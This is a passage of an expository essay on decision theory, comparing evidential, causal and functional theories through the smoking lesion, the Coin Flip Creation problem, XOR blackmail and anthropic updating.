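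Lewis accepted that no Newcomb problem can arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell before they act how strong those beliefs and desires are.

The worked example shows how much self-knowledge the defense can require. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that she has the urge. If she updates on the population's smoking rates, she would be about 99.9% sure after smoking and about 95.7% sure after abstaining, so her estimated risk of cancer would be about 2 percentage points higher if she smoked. She would abstain, because avoiding that extra risk is worth about $21,000 to her, far more than the $1,000 she gains by smoking. She would smoke only if she were more than about 99.95%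 sure of her urge, and higher stakes would require even greater certainty.

However, those smoking rates describe people who act on urges they can feel. If an agent cannot tell whether she has the urge, it is unclear how it could affect a choice she makes by calculating expected values, since she would do the same calculation with or without it. Her choice would then provide little evidence about the urge, and the population's statistics would not apply to her.

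Yudkowsky and Soares ran into this problem when they tried to state the case formally. They needed an agent who chooses without knowing which of two utility functions is hers. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her if she has the lesion and –$1 if she doesn't. An FDT agent with the lesion still smokes, because smoking does not change the probability, p, that she has it, and she comes out ahead by p × $1,000. But Eells had already complained that the problem becomes contrived if agents must choose without knowing their own desires, and Yudkowsky and Soares agreed.

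Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the problem is unfair to EDT for another reason. If everyone followed the abstaining form of EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. For the correlation to be accurate, the agent must live among people who decide differently from her, and she must not know this or know what she herself wants. They conclude that EDT can handle the case with a tickle defense and can "rightfully claim abuse", and they advise philosophers to stop using the problem.

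This is a large concession, since they had introduced the problem to show why EDT's success in Newcomb's problem was not enough. Their abstract still lists it among the problems where FDT does better than EDT. Their remaining argument against EDT depends on other examples, mainly a form of blackmail in which an evidential agent pays even if she knows herself perfectly.

Huttegger defends the self-knowledge assumption more directly. He thinks we should compare the best version of each theory, and notes that CDT is demanding too, since a causal agent must identify and weigh every relevant causal relationship. He also cites the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who argued that people can know their beliefs without being able to put them into words. If beliefs can be unconscious, so can beliefs about beliefs. This defense answers Lewis if the aim is to find the right ideal standard, but it does not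 help a person who can't tell how much she wants a cigarette.

### A lesion that affects reasoning

The defense also assumes that the lesion does not affect the agent's reasoning. The traditional name is misleading here because readers may think of a brain lesion. *Smoking Lesion*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, makes this point and recommends a version about toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection. The entry attributes the decision to abstain to "naive" EDT.

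One reader of Ahmed's book imagined the lesion as a sophisticated parasite that works on its host for decades, rewarding her for hard thought and simple explanations until she finds theories such as EDT attractive. Since the parasite affects how she decides as well as what she wants, her decision could give her further evidence about it even after she notices an urge to smoke. This reader thought an evidential agent should then abstain, and found that answer intuitive.

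A commenter in *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, a forum discussion, replied that a case like this is ill defined. If the lesion damages the agent's ability to reason, she may be unable to carry out some of the strategies being compared, or may do so only some of the time. That is a good objection to a lesion that forces people to smoke, because then there is no choice to evaluate. It is weaker against a condition that makes people more likely to accept one decision theory than another, because they still deliberate and can still do either act.

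An evidential theorist could extend the defense by treating the agent's knowledge of her algorithm as another tickle. If she already knows that she follows EDT, and the lesion affects only which theory people follow, she learns nothing more about the lesion from her act. But she may know which theory she follows without having worked out what it recommends. If the lesion is correlated with that recommendation, her conclusion can still be evidence about whether she has it. EDT may then advise her to abstain, and its defenders have to argue that this advice is right. Treutlein did so for a related case, the Coin Flip Creation problem, where he thought evidence should count even though no tickle is available.

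### Whether the defense makes EDT two-box

The most serious objection is that the defense may also lead evidential agents to two-box in Newcomb's problem. An agent could introspect, discover that she is inclined to take one box, and infer that box B is probably full. If her inclination screens off her act from the prediction, taking both boxes gives her no further evidence that box B is empty, so she would take both. EDT would then lose the advantage over CDT that attracted many people to it.

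Eells accepted this result and argued that evidential agents take both boxes. Yudkowsky notes that most decision theorists at the time considered two-boxing rational, so they saw the result as a point in the defense's favour. Yudkowsky, who wanted agents to chew gum and take one box, thought it would be unsatisfying to apply the defense to one problem but not the other without a reason.

The reason can be found in what the prediction depends on. Consider two predictors:

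- The first predictor reads the agent's inclination a day in advance and fills box B if she leans towards one-boxing. An agent who knows her inclination learns nothing more about the box from her choice, so under EDT she takes both boxes.
- The second predictor works through the agent's entire deliberation, including any change of mind, and is right 99% of the time. If she leans towards one-boxing but finally takes both boxes, box B is empty with probability 0.99. Her inclination does not screen off her choice, and under EDT she takes one box.

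The first predictor resembles the lesion, and she would soon become unreliable, because evidential agents who leaned towards one-boxing would all take both boxes, contrary to her predictions. If Newcomb's problem stipulates that the predictor is reliable about such agents, the prediction must track the final decision. No earlier inner state can then screen off the decision from the prediction, because if the agent had been in the same state but decided otherwise, the predictor would have predicted that decision instead.

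*Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) draws a similar distinction. In a standard Newcomb problem, the predictor really predicts the agent's decision, whereas in a non-standard one she interferes with the decision to make her forecast come true. The paper argues that examples involving genes and other common causes are equivalent to the non-standard kind, and that causal and evidential theories, when properly qualified, disagree only about the standard kind. On this view, a theorist can consistently smoke and take one box.

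### Deliberation as a source of evidence

The reply leaves one possible tickle, the agent's state of mind at the end of her deliberation. Eells used the word "metatickle" for a proposition about the agent's own beliefs and desires. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that she acts on the beliefs and desires she has when deliberation ends. By then she knows what she is about to do, so she can learn almost nothing new from the act itself. If she can still revise her choice at that point, it seems she should take both boxes.

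Yudkowsky describes the resulting procedure as a series of tentative decisions. The agent reaches a first decision, treats it as evidence about herself, reconsiders, and repeats this until her decision stops changing. He objects that nothing guarantees the process will end.

Brian Skyrms tested the idea in the 1980s with a model of deliberation, which Huttegger reconstructs. Let x be the agent's probability that she will take both boxes. Let d be the difference between the probability that box B is full given one-boxing and the probability that it is full given two-boxing. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × d – $1,000 more than two-boxing, so it has the higher expected value whenever d is above 0.001. Skyrms assumed that x moves towards whichever act currently looks better, and that d shrinks smoothly to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act. Her deliberation then goes like this:

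1. While she is undecided, d is large. One-boxing looks better, and x falls.
2. As she becomes more confident that she will one-box, d shrinks. When it reaches 0.001, the two acts look equally good and x stops falling.
3. If x fell any further, two-boxing would look better and x would rise again. She therefore stays where she is.

For example, let d equal 3.92 × x × (1 – x), so that d is 0.98 when she is evenly divided. She then settles at about 99.97% sure that she will take one box. She becomes certain of two-boxing only if she starts out more than about 99.97% sure of it. Skyrms writes that the almost-decided one-boxer still has "those nagging Eellsian doubts". Since both acts look equally good to her, both are arguably permissible, whereas one-boxing is impermissible under CDT. The metatickle therefore fails to reconcile the theories.

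Eells responded with a model in which the agent also feels some urgency to decide, and so does not stay undecided. Huttegger objects that this adds a new attitude to EDT and so makes it a different decision theory.

Huttegger's model keeps Skyrms's rule for x but changes the assumption about d. In Skyrms's model, the agent stops learning about herself when the two acts look equally good, even though the acts are still correlated with the contents of the box. Huttegger sees no reason for her to stop there. He lets the two conditional probabilities move towards each other throughout deliberation and assumes that they stay equal once they meet.

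Suppose the probability that the opaque box contains $1,000,000 starts at 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing. One-boxing is then worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, so the agent leans towards one-boxing. As she learns about her own inclinations, the gap between the probabilities narrows. Once it falls below 0.001, two-boxing looks better, and she eventually becomes certain that she will take both boxes. Her preference can switch before the correlation disappears completely, so the tickle does not have to be perfect. Huttegger shows that a wide range of models with these general features lead to the same choice.

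The result depends heavily on the assumption that deliberation removes the correlation, and Huttegger does not think it always does. The assumption fails if the agent believes that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can discover herself, and she may then still take one box. Huttegger says such an agent does not see herself as acting with "integrity", meaning choosing purely from her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts. She thinks hidden factors also influence her. He adds that a causal agent can be in the same position, and takes both boxes only because CDT ignores the correlation.

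A defender of one-boxing can question whether the correlation between choice and prediction requires hidden factors. An agent's choice might follow entirely from her beliefs, desires and decision rule, and she might still not know what she will choose until she has finished reasoning. A predictor who has already run the same reasoning knows her choice before she does, including any last-minute change of mind, so the correlation lasts for as long as she has a choice to make. Huttegger's model does not show that evidential agents two-box in this version of the problem, which is the one Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind. Frank Ramsey's stronger thesis, that a person's present choice is never evidence for her about the past, would imply that they do.

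The metatickle approach also works less well in unstable problems, where leaning towards one act makes another look better. Huttegger's framework may then not lead the agent to a settled choice, and the outcome can depend on exactly how the model specifies the tickle. For problems with two acts and two states whose payoffs follow certain simple patterns, one can work out in advance whether the specification matters.

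## The Coin Flip Creation problem and evidence from one's own origins

Under the tickle defense, an evidential agent can smoke if she knows her own desires well enough to learn nothing more from her act. Treutlein went further in *Did EDT get it right all along?*, arguing that an agent who lacks this knowledge should use any evidence her act carries about the outcome, even if that evidence comes from a gene or another cause she cannot influence.

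### Genes and algorithms

An early online defender of EDT had come close to this view when comparing EDT with TDT. The writer was unsure of having understood TDT, and described it as EDT applied only to an agent's cognitive algorithms. On this reading, a TDT agent treats her choice of an act as evidence that algorithms like hers tend to produce it, but ignores what the act indicates about the rest of the world. The writer asked why she should ignore this, since genes are also a kind of algorithm, but remained undecided about the smoking lesion.

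The comparison is right about which correlations matter under TDT, though a TDT agent intervenes on her algorithm's output instead of conditioning on it. A supporter of TDT would answer that a gene doesn't work out what the agent should do. If she had reasoned to a different conclusion, a copy of her would have too, but her genes would have been the same.

The writer was also interested in an argument about simulated worlds. If a civilisation decides to run simulations, this is evidence that other civilisations do too, and therefore that it is living in a simulation itself. If it treats its simulated inhabitants kindly, this is evidence that its own simulators are kind. A logical decision theorist could accept much of this, because the civilisations may be running similar decision procedures. A case that separates EDT from the logical theories needs a common cause that is not a decision procedure.

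### The Two-Boxing Gene

Oesterheld proposed such a case in 2015, in *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*. A study finds that most people who two-box in problems like this one have a certain gene, and that one-boxers lack it. Omega, the usual name for the predictor, looks only at the agent's DNA and does not simulate her. Omega puts $1,000,000 in box B if she lacks the gene and leaves it empty otherwise. Box A holds $1,000 as usual.

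Suppose that 90% of two-boxers have the gene. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 to an evidential agent, and two-boxing is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. Oesterheld assumed that most readers of LessWrong would take one box, although he thought both CDT and TDT recommended taking two. Yet the case seems to match Yudkowsky's chewing gum problem, in which most of those readers would chew the gum. Taking box A corresponds to chewing the gum, and an empty box B corresponds to the abscess.

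Oesterheld suspected that people tacitly assume a tickle in the gum problem. The two-boxing gene might work differently, for example by making its carriers comfortable with causal decision theory or affecting how they interpret the study.

One commenter replied with the example of a gene that makes people sneeze in bright light. Omega gives $1,000,000 to everyone who has the gene, then shines a light at each person and pays $1,000 for not sneezing. Carriers who can hold back the sneeze should do so, and there is no point in asking what the others should do. But this gene works through an urge, so the example leaves out the feature Oesterheld wanted to test.

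Another commenter thought the study mattered only if its subjects had known what the agent knows and had reasoned as she does. If they had mostly chosen on impulse, she could take both boxes. Oesterheld agreed that the subjects had to be similar to the agent, and suggested that the researchers tell them about an earlier study. However, the more the subjects resemble the agent, the closer the study comes to a simulation of her.

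Wei Dai found a related ambiguity. He argued that UDT's advice depends on how Omega selects the gene:

- Omega might pick a human gene at random and fill box B for anyone who lacks it. The agent happens to live in a world where Omega picked a gene that correlates with two-boxing. The choices of UDT agents don't affect which gene Omega picks, so the same boxes are full whatever they do, and they gain $1,000 by taking both.
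- Omega might look for the most common gene that correlates with two-boxing. If UDT agents take both boxes, this may be the gene that leads people to follow UDT, and they will find box B empty. If they take one box, that gene no longer correlates with two-boxing, so Omega checks for a different one and they get the million.

Wei Dai compared the gum problem to the version with random selection, because nobody in the gum problem searched for a gene that correlates with chewing and then gave its carriers abscesses. Oesterheld had meant the version in which Omega searches for the correlated gene, but he still couldn't see how it differed from the gum problem. Treutlein concluded that Omega indirectly simulates UDT's algorithm by searching. A logical theory might therefore recommend one-boxing too, and the Two-Boxing Gene might not be a medical Newcomb problem.

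### A coin that fixes the choice and the money

Treutlein designed the Coin Flip Creation problem to remove this ambiguity. He posted it on 24 January 2017, nine months before the FDT paper, so it addresses TDT and UDT.

The agent faces Newcomb's two boxes. Omega, whom she trusts completely, tells her that it created her and tossed a coin that day. If the coin landed heads, Omega made her so that she would one-box in this problem, and put $1,000,000 in box B. If it landed tails, Omega made her so that she would two-box, and left box B empty. (Treutlein labels the boxes the other way round.) She doesn't know how Omega determined her choice. It may have installed EDT or CDT in her source code, or added a single fixed rule to an ordinary human brain.

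| Coin | What she will do | Box B | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Tails** | Two-box | Empty | $1,000 |

The theories evaluate her options as follows:

- **EDT:** If she one-boxes, the coin certainly landed heads, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000. If she two-boxes, it certainly landed tails, so two-boxing is worth $1,000. She takes one box.
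- **CDT:** Her act does not affect the coin, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. One-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. She takes both boxes.
- **TDT:** The coin does not compute her decision, so supposing a different output of her algorithm leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. The values are again $500,000 and $501,000, and she takes both boxes.

The verdict for TDT matches the one Yudkowsky wanted in the gum problem. EDT can recommend one-boxing even if the correlation is imperfect. If agents act as Omega intended with probability r, whichever way the coin lands, one-boxing has the higher conditional value when r is above 50.05%, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem.

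Treutlein was less sure about UDT. He quoted a LessWrong post according to which a UDT agent ignores the lesion's influence on her source code and chooses as if she were writing the code from scratch. He objected that anything an agent does to her own code also has physical causes, so it can correlate with events such as the coin toss. An agent who ignores this correlation and two-boxes ends up in the world without the million. Being updateless doesn't seem to help her either, because she had no decision to make before the toss.

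He also considered a quantum coin that lands heads in half of all worlds and tails in the other half. If the agent cares only about herself, EDT still recommends one-boxing, because one-boxing is evidence that she is in a heads world. If she cares equally about everyone Omega creates, she is indifferent, because half of them get $1,000,000 and half get $1,000 whatever she does.

### Adding a simulation

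In Version 2, Omega tosses the coin and creates the agent as before, but then simulates her decision and puts the million in box B only if the simulation one-boxes. Since the coin also determines what the simulation does, one-boxers still always get $1,000,000 and two-boxers always get $1,000.

| | Original: one-box / two-box | Version 2: one-box / two-box |
|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | $1,000,000 / $1,000 | $1,000,000 / $1,000 |
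| **CDT** | $500,000 / $501,000 | $500,000 / $501,000 |
| **TDT** | $500,000 / $501,000 | $1,000,000 / $1,000 |

A TDT agent now takes one box, because the simulation runs her algorithm and its result determines whether box B is full. Treutlein thought UDT would probably recommend one-boxing here too. He found it confusing that the best choice should change even though the correlation between choice and payoff stays the same.

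A logical theorist can answer that correlations alone don't determine which act is best. Two worlds could have identical statistics on smoking and cancer, even though smoking causes cancer in one and a lesion causes both smoking and cancer in the other. Most people would say that smokers have a reason to quit only in the first world. Anyone who agrees already thinks that the best act can differ when the correlations are the same, and so has no reason to be troubled by Version 2.

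Still, it is odd that a TDT agent reverses her choice in Version 2 because of a simulation whose result never differs from what the coin has already settled. To justify the reversal, she has to suppose that her algorithm might output "two-box" after the coin landed heads, although Omega built her so that it would not. Her reasoning therefore depends on a logical counterfactual, whereas an evidential agent doesn't need to consider the combination of heads and two-boxing.

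### Whether the agent has a choice

Many people told Treutlein that an agent whose source code Omega has written in this way has no choice. He replied that everyone is in this situation, since physics determines what we decide, both in ordinary life and in Newcomb's problem. Even an agent who knows her own source code has to treat her decision as open while she deliberates, or she can't compare her options.

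This reply answers a general worry about determinism, but Omega's agents may be more constrained than ordinary deterministic agents, who can respond to advice and arguments. If Omega added a fixed rule that overrides the agent's conclusions, her deliberation makes no difference, and asking what she should do seems pointless. If Omega installed a decision theory instead, her act still results from her reasoning. Treutlein's description allows either method, but his argument is more convincing if we assume Omega installed a theory.

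Another commenter pointed out that an agent who always one-boxes could not take part, because Omega could not create her after the coin landed tails. The commenter was wary of problems that exclude some decision algorithms. Excluding some agents is a serious drawback in a test of decision theories, because the test should put agents with different theories in the same situation.

### Three gurus

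One commenter on Treutlein's post imagined three gurus who raise orphans and teach them CDT, EDT and a logical decision theory. Omega creates six children, three after heads and three after tails, and gives each guru one heads child and one tails child. When the children face the boxes, both of the evidential guru's pupils try to take one box. The heads child succeeds, but the tails child finds that she has mysteriously taken both. Both of the causal guru's pupils try to take two boxes, but the heads child takes only one. The same happens to the logical guru's pupils. Each pair's winnings add up to $1,001,000, so no guru's pupils earn more than another's. The commenter concluded that the problem separates what agents intend from what they do, and that EDT deserves no credit for the heads children's winnings.

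Treutlein answered that if the gurus can change how the children decide, the correlation with the coin disappears and the example no longer describes his problem. If the gurus can't, Omega must have allowed for their teaching. It could have made each tails child someone who would find the case for one-boxing unconvincing. She would then two-box because she wanted to, and nothing mysterious would happen. He joked that readers who rejected his argument might be living in the tails world.

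He added that the same objection would apply to Newcomb's problem if the predictor had made its forecast ten years ago and the agent had since studied with a guru. The commenter replied that this depends on what the predictor foresaw. If it knew only how she would have chosen ten years ago, her present decision has no logical connection to the money, and she should take both boxes. If it foresaw how she would choose today, after the guru's lessons, she should take one. Treutlein largely agreed, but didn't think this contradicted his main points.

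His answer explains why none of the children has to feel thwarted, but makes the comparison between theories less informative. If the coin determines who finds EDT convincing, evidential agents are richer only because Omega gives the million to people it has made evidential. Under Yudkowsky's test of advance commitment, the case is in the same category as the smoking lesion, because the agent does not exist until Omega has tossed the coin.

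### Whether UDT recommends one-boxing

Another commenter, who had spent years applying UDT to such problems, argued that UDT agrees with EDT here. An agent can prove from the problem's description that if she one-boxes, she will find the million. A proof-based version of UDT needs only this conditional, not a proof of how the coin landed or of what she will do. A self-interested UDT agent would therefore take one box, and an altruistic one would be indifferent. But this argument requires a perfect correlation. If agents acted as Omega intended only 99% of the time, the agent couldn't prove the conditional and would need a rule for using probabilities.

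Another commenter reached the same verdict by asking where the agent could exist. An agent who one-boxes can't exist in the tails world, because Omega would have created someone else there. By choosing how to act, she in effect chooses which world she lives in, and the heads world is better.

Treutlein found this plausible but asked why the same reasoning wouldn't apply to the smoking lesion. A UDT agent who abstains might be less likely to exist in a world where she has the gene. If the people in the study followed another theory, or didn't know its results, she could smoke, but an evidential agent who knew this could smoke too. He suspected that this interpretation would make UDT equivalent to an updateless form of EDT. He would have welcomed that result because conditional probabilities seem easier to formalise. The defender of UDT would not commit to an answer about the lesion until someone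 restated the problem in terms of Omega and said whether the agent was altruistic.

If UDT agents do reason about where they can exist, they share one of EDT's problems. Treutlein applied the idea to an example from Soares in which an agent takes a certain box only if gamma rays strike it. An agent reasoning this way would avoid the box, because taking it would mean existing only in worlds where the rays had struck. Soares and Fallenstein rejected EDT partly because of a similar case with cosmic rays.

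### The 2022 rebuttal

Commenters also defended two-boxing directly. One agreed that an FDT agent takes both boxes and saw nothing wrong with that. If the coin landed tails, Omega made the agent a two-boxer, and no other theory would have been available to her. If it landed heads, Omega made her a one-boxer, so she isn't following FDT. Her decision to two-box doesn't make the coin land tails.

A rebuttal posted on 30 March 2022 developed this into an argument that the problem is irrelevant to decision theory. Its author thought of Newcomb's problem as a question about which decision procedure to run, since the predictor may have simulated that procedure. In the Coin Flip Creation problem, the coin has already settled which procedure the agent runs. The description therefore contains the answer in both cases, so it makes no sense to ask which theory does best. The author extended this objection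 to Version 2, where the coin also fixes the procedure.

The rebuttal is convincing if the question is which procedure would earn the most, because nobody in the story gets to choose a procedure. It is less convincing from the point of view of the agent, who doesn't know how the coin landed and may not yet know what her own reasoning will recommend. The rebuttal also separates the two cases in a way that resembles the causal argument for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, which an evidential theorist already rejects.

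### Whether good news is a reason to act

Treutlein's argument for one-boxing can be set out as follows:

1. One-boxing is conclusive evidence that the coin landed heads and that box B is full.
2. The agent has no earlier evidence, such as a tickle, that already tells her how the coin landed.
3. An agent should act on a correlation between her act and the outcome even if neither her act nor her decision function influences that outcome.
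4. So she should take one box.

The problem's description guarantees the first premise, but the second depends on how much she knows about herself. Suppose that agents act as Omega intended 99% of the time, and that she is already 99% sure the coin landed heads. Heads is then about 99.99% likely given that she one-boxes, but only 50% likely given that she two-boxes, so one-boxing is worth about $999,900 and two-boxing $501,000. Under EDT, she should take both boxes only if she began about 99.999% sure of heads, so a strong hint about her origins would not be enough to change the recommendation.

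The dispute therefore depends mainly on the third premise. Treutlein supported it by asking why an agent should not use evidence that helps her achieve her goals. But causal and functional theorists deny that this evidence helps her, since they think she only learns from it how well she has already done.

Like Oesterheld, Treutlein objected that causal reasoning relies on impossible outcomes, such as two-boxing after the coin has landed heads. A commenter replied that a thermostat influences a room's temperature without violating determinism, and Treutlein conceded that his objection was probably weak.

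That leaves the intuition that one-boxing is obviously right in this case. One commenter pointed out that a causal theorist could just as well start from the intuition that patients should choose treatments for their effects, and reject EDT for getting medical cases wrong. An evidential theorist can reply that real patients usually know enough about themselves to screen off such correlations. But this reply defends EDT's advice by showing that it agrees with CDT's, so it doesn't support the third premise in cases where the two theories disagree.

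Treutlein claimed only that, from the agent's own point of view, evidence from her acts can help her achieve her goals, and he asked why a future AI should not be allowed to use such evidence. He did not claim that the problem shows which decision theory to build into an AI. He wrote that nobody would toss a coin before creating an AI, and that an outside observer would see only Omega forcing the agent to choose one way or the other.

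## Blackmail, and whether an evidential agent should update

An agent who treats good news as a reason to act may also be willing to pay for good news, and a skilled predictor can exploit this. MIRI's blackmail problems are based on this weakness, and the tickle defense doesn't solve them.

### From a trading program to XOR blackmail

Benja Fallenstein of MIRI designed an early version of the blackmail problem for artificial agents, which would presumably know their own utility functions. A program that follows evidential decision theory trades on the stock market and assigns a probability of 0.4% to a scandal that would cost it $150,000,000. A trustworthy researcher has read the program's code, can predict what it will do, and knows whether there is a scandal. The researcher could not sell that information for much, because the program already assigns a scandal a low probability. Instead,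 the researcher demands money under a rule the program knows about. The researcher sends the demand if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or if there is a scandal and the program would not pay. Once the demand arrives, paying is proof that there is no scandal, so the program pays.

The FDT papers use a domestic version called XOR blackmail. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.) A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She thinks there is a 1% chance that it is true. An honest predictor finds out whether it is, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of these statements is true:

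- There are no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- There are termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains this rule. If the predictor never errs, the possibilities are:

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She would pay** | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| **She would refuse** | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

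Once the letter has arrived, an evidential agent reasons that if she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000, whereas if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. She therefore pays. But a homeowner with a policy of paying loses 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990 on average, while one with a policy of refusing loses only $10,000. The policy of paying leads the predictor to send her the letter in the 99% of cases where she has no termites, and it does not make termites any less likely.

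The evidential agent would pay a perfect predictor any sum below $1,000,000. If the predictor asked for $900,000, a policy of paying would cost her $901,000 on average. She would pay the original demand even if the predictor were imperfect. If the forecasts are right 99% of the time, the probability of termites after the letter arrives is about 0.01% if she pays and 50% if she refuses, so she pays. An accuracy of just over 51% is enough.

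Causal agents refuse to pay because paying doesn't remove termites. Functional agents also refuse, because the output of their decision function affects who receives a letter but not whether there are termites.

In Newcomb's problem, EDT's defenders can point out that one-boxers end up richer. In the blackmail case, whether payers or refusers end up richer depends on which homeowners we count. Among those who have received the letter, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000. Among all homeowners who have heard the rumour, those who would refuse are $990 better off on average. Payers do better in the first group only because the predictor sends the letter to payers with sound houses and refusers with infested ones.

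An evidential agent also prefers not to pay before the letter arrives, but prefers to pay afterwards. One reader of Fallenstein's example noted that a program that learned of the scheme in advance would send the researcher's emails straight to its spam folder. Evidential theorists begin their main reply to blackmail with this reversal.

### Choosing a policy before the letter

An updateless evidential agent chooses her policy without first conditioning on the letter. Her choice of policy is no evidence about termites, so their probability is 1% under either policy. She expects to lose $10,990 if her policy is to pay and $10,000 if it is to refuse, so she refuses. She would refuse at any probability of termites below 100%, because a policy of paying costs an extra $1,000 whenever the house is sound and never saves anything. The calculation uses only conditional probabilities, so an evidential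 theorist can answer the objection without logical counterfactuals.

Blackmail works only on agents who both update on the letter and use conditional probabilities, so giving up either is enough to avoid it. A causal agent, for example, updates and still refuses to pay. Blackmail therefore doesn't show that updating is the mistake. To show that, an evidential theorist needs other cases, such as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where causal and evidential agents both miss out on the million because they update.

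Not updating is also hard to accept once the letter has arrived. If the predictor never errs, a homeowner who refuses to pay can be certain that her house is infested, and one who pays can be certain that it isn't. The updateless agent refuses because that policy does better across all the cases she once considered possible, even though she now knows that most of them are not hers.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who defends updating in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, accepts that an evidential agent should pay. He writes that once she has a letter from a perfect predictor, it is logically impossible for her to refuse and then find that the disaster did not happen. He adds that she is free to commit to refusing before any letter arrives.

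### Not knowing whether one is the simulation

In *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* (2017), Johannes Treutlein suggested that an agent who updates might behave more like an updateless agent than she first appears to. He points out that a predictor who simulates an agent has to leave her unable to tell whether she is the simulation, because otherwise the simulation would no longer show what the real agent would do. An agent who realises this doesn't know her exact position in the problem, so she reasons from a more impartial standpoint.

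*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* argues that both evidential and causal agents will take one box, even when the boxes are transparent, if they are unsure whether they are the predictor's simulation. If the agent is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill box B, which increases the final payoff by a factor of 1,000. Even a small chance of this gain would outweigh the $1,000 she leaves behind, and in one version of the problem the chance that she is simulated is two-thirds. The argument assumes that a simulated agent cares about what the real one receives.

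In XOR blackmail, the outcome depends on how she updates on information about who and where she is, which philosophers call anthropic updating. Two rules give different answers:

- **Self-indication assumption (SIA):** She shifts probability towards a world in proportion to how many observers there share her observation.
- **Minimal self-sampling assumption (minimal SSA):** She only rules out worlds in which nobody makes her observation.

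Suppose the predictor simulates the homeowner once and always shows the simulation a letter, and suppose she cares only about real losses. Under minimal SSA, the letter rules nothing out, because the simulation sees it whether or not there are termites. The probability of termites stays at 1%, and she refuses to pay.

Under SIA, she counts observers. If she is someone who pays, two homeowners see the letter when the house is sound (the simulation and the real one), but only one does when it is infested. The probability of termites is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 2 × 0.99), or about 0.5%. If she is someone who refuses, the counts are reversed and the probability is about 2%. She expects to lose about $6,000 by paying and $19,800 by refusing, so she pays. The predictor would have to run at least 20 simulations before she would refuse under SIA. Simulation alone therefore doesn't protect an evidential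 agent from blackmail if she updates in this way.

### The calculator bet

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that evidential agents have to be updateless, because updating can make them count the same evidence twice. In his example, an agent initially gives a mathematical statement, X, a probability of 50%. A calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that X is true. She should clearly bet on X as if it were 99% likely. But EDT recommends betting as if it were 99.99% likely, under these assumptions:

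- She cares equally about what all her copies win.
- The universe is so large that many copies of her, N in all, face the same decision.
- She treats uncertainty about mathematics like any other uncertainty.
- She updates on the calculator's report, and then compares the conditional expected values of her acts.

Suppose someone offers her a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. At a probability of 99%, a single bet is worth 0.99 × $1 – 0.01 × $1,000 = –$9.01, so she ought to refuse. But if X is true, 0.99N copies have seen the calculator report "true", and they will all bet if she does. If X is false, only 0.01N copies have seen this. She therefore values the bet at

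0.99 × 0.99N × $1 – 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 = $0.88N

and accepts. She has used the calculator's report once to raise the probability of X to 99%, and again to work out how many copies are betting. If she had kept her original 50%, the value would be 0.5 × 0.99N × $1 – 0.5 × 0.01N × $1,000 = –$4.505N, and she would refuse. She would then accept bets only at odds that match 99%.

An evidential agent who cares about all her copies already counts them when she makes a decision, so Christiano concluded that she should not also update beforehand. He thought the usual arguments for updating show only how an agent should bet, which she can work out from her original probabilities.

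The example leaves out the copies whose calculators reported "false". One reader imagined that they bet against X whenever she bets on it. Whether or not X is true, 0.99N copies then win $1 each and 0.01N lose $1,000 each, a total loss of $9.01N, so she refuses the bet even though she has updated. The double counting therefore matters only when the number of copies who bet depends on whether X is true, for example when only those who see "true" are offered the bet.

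Another reader extended the problem to evidence from proofs. Suppose X is true exactly when two independent statements are both true, and each has a 50% probability. Half of the copies try to prove one statement and half try to prove the other, and they succeed whenever the statement is true. An agent who has proved the first statement should think X is 50% likely. But if X is false, only half as many copies have a proof and can bet as if it is true. She therefore bets as if X were twice as likely to be true as false. To avoid this, she would have to ignore her own proofs as well as her observations.

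Under SIA, an evidential agent may create copies of herself to improve her evidence. Suppose she has $10 for charity and could spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. She can also easily create 1,000 copies of herself in her present state of mind. She considers buying the ticket and then making the copies only if she wins. The expected number of observers in her situation is 1,001 × 0.01 = 10.01 from winning and 0.99 from losing, so under SIA she has a 10.01 / 11 = 91% chance of being in a world where she wins. The plan appears to be worth $91 to the charity, but the ticket is really worth $1. DiGiovanni doesn't discuss this lottery in his post, but he finds this kind of "managing the anthropic news" counterintuitive. He thinks it is no worse in principle than paying in XOR blackmail.

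### DiGiovanni's defense of updating

A Dutch book that the philosopher R. Briggs described in 2010 makes a similar objection. Scientists toss a fair coin on Sunday and put an agent called Beauty to sleep. They wake her on Monday if the coin landed heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it landed tails. She can't tell the awakenings apart. They offer her one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes. With one choice of amounts, the payoffs are:

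| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Sunday's bet** | Wins $17 | Loses $14 |
| **Bets on waking** | Loses $19 | Wins $6 twice |
| **Total** | Loses $2 | Loses $2 |

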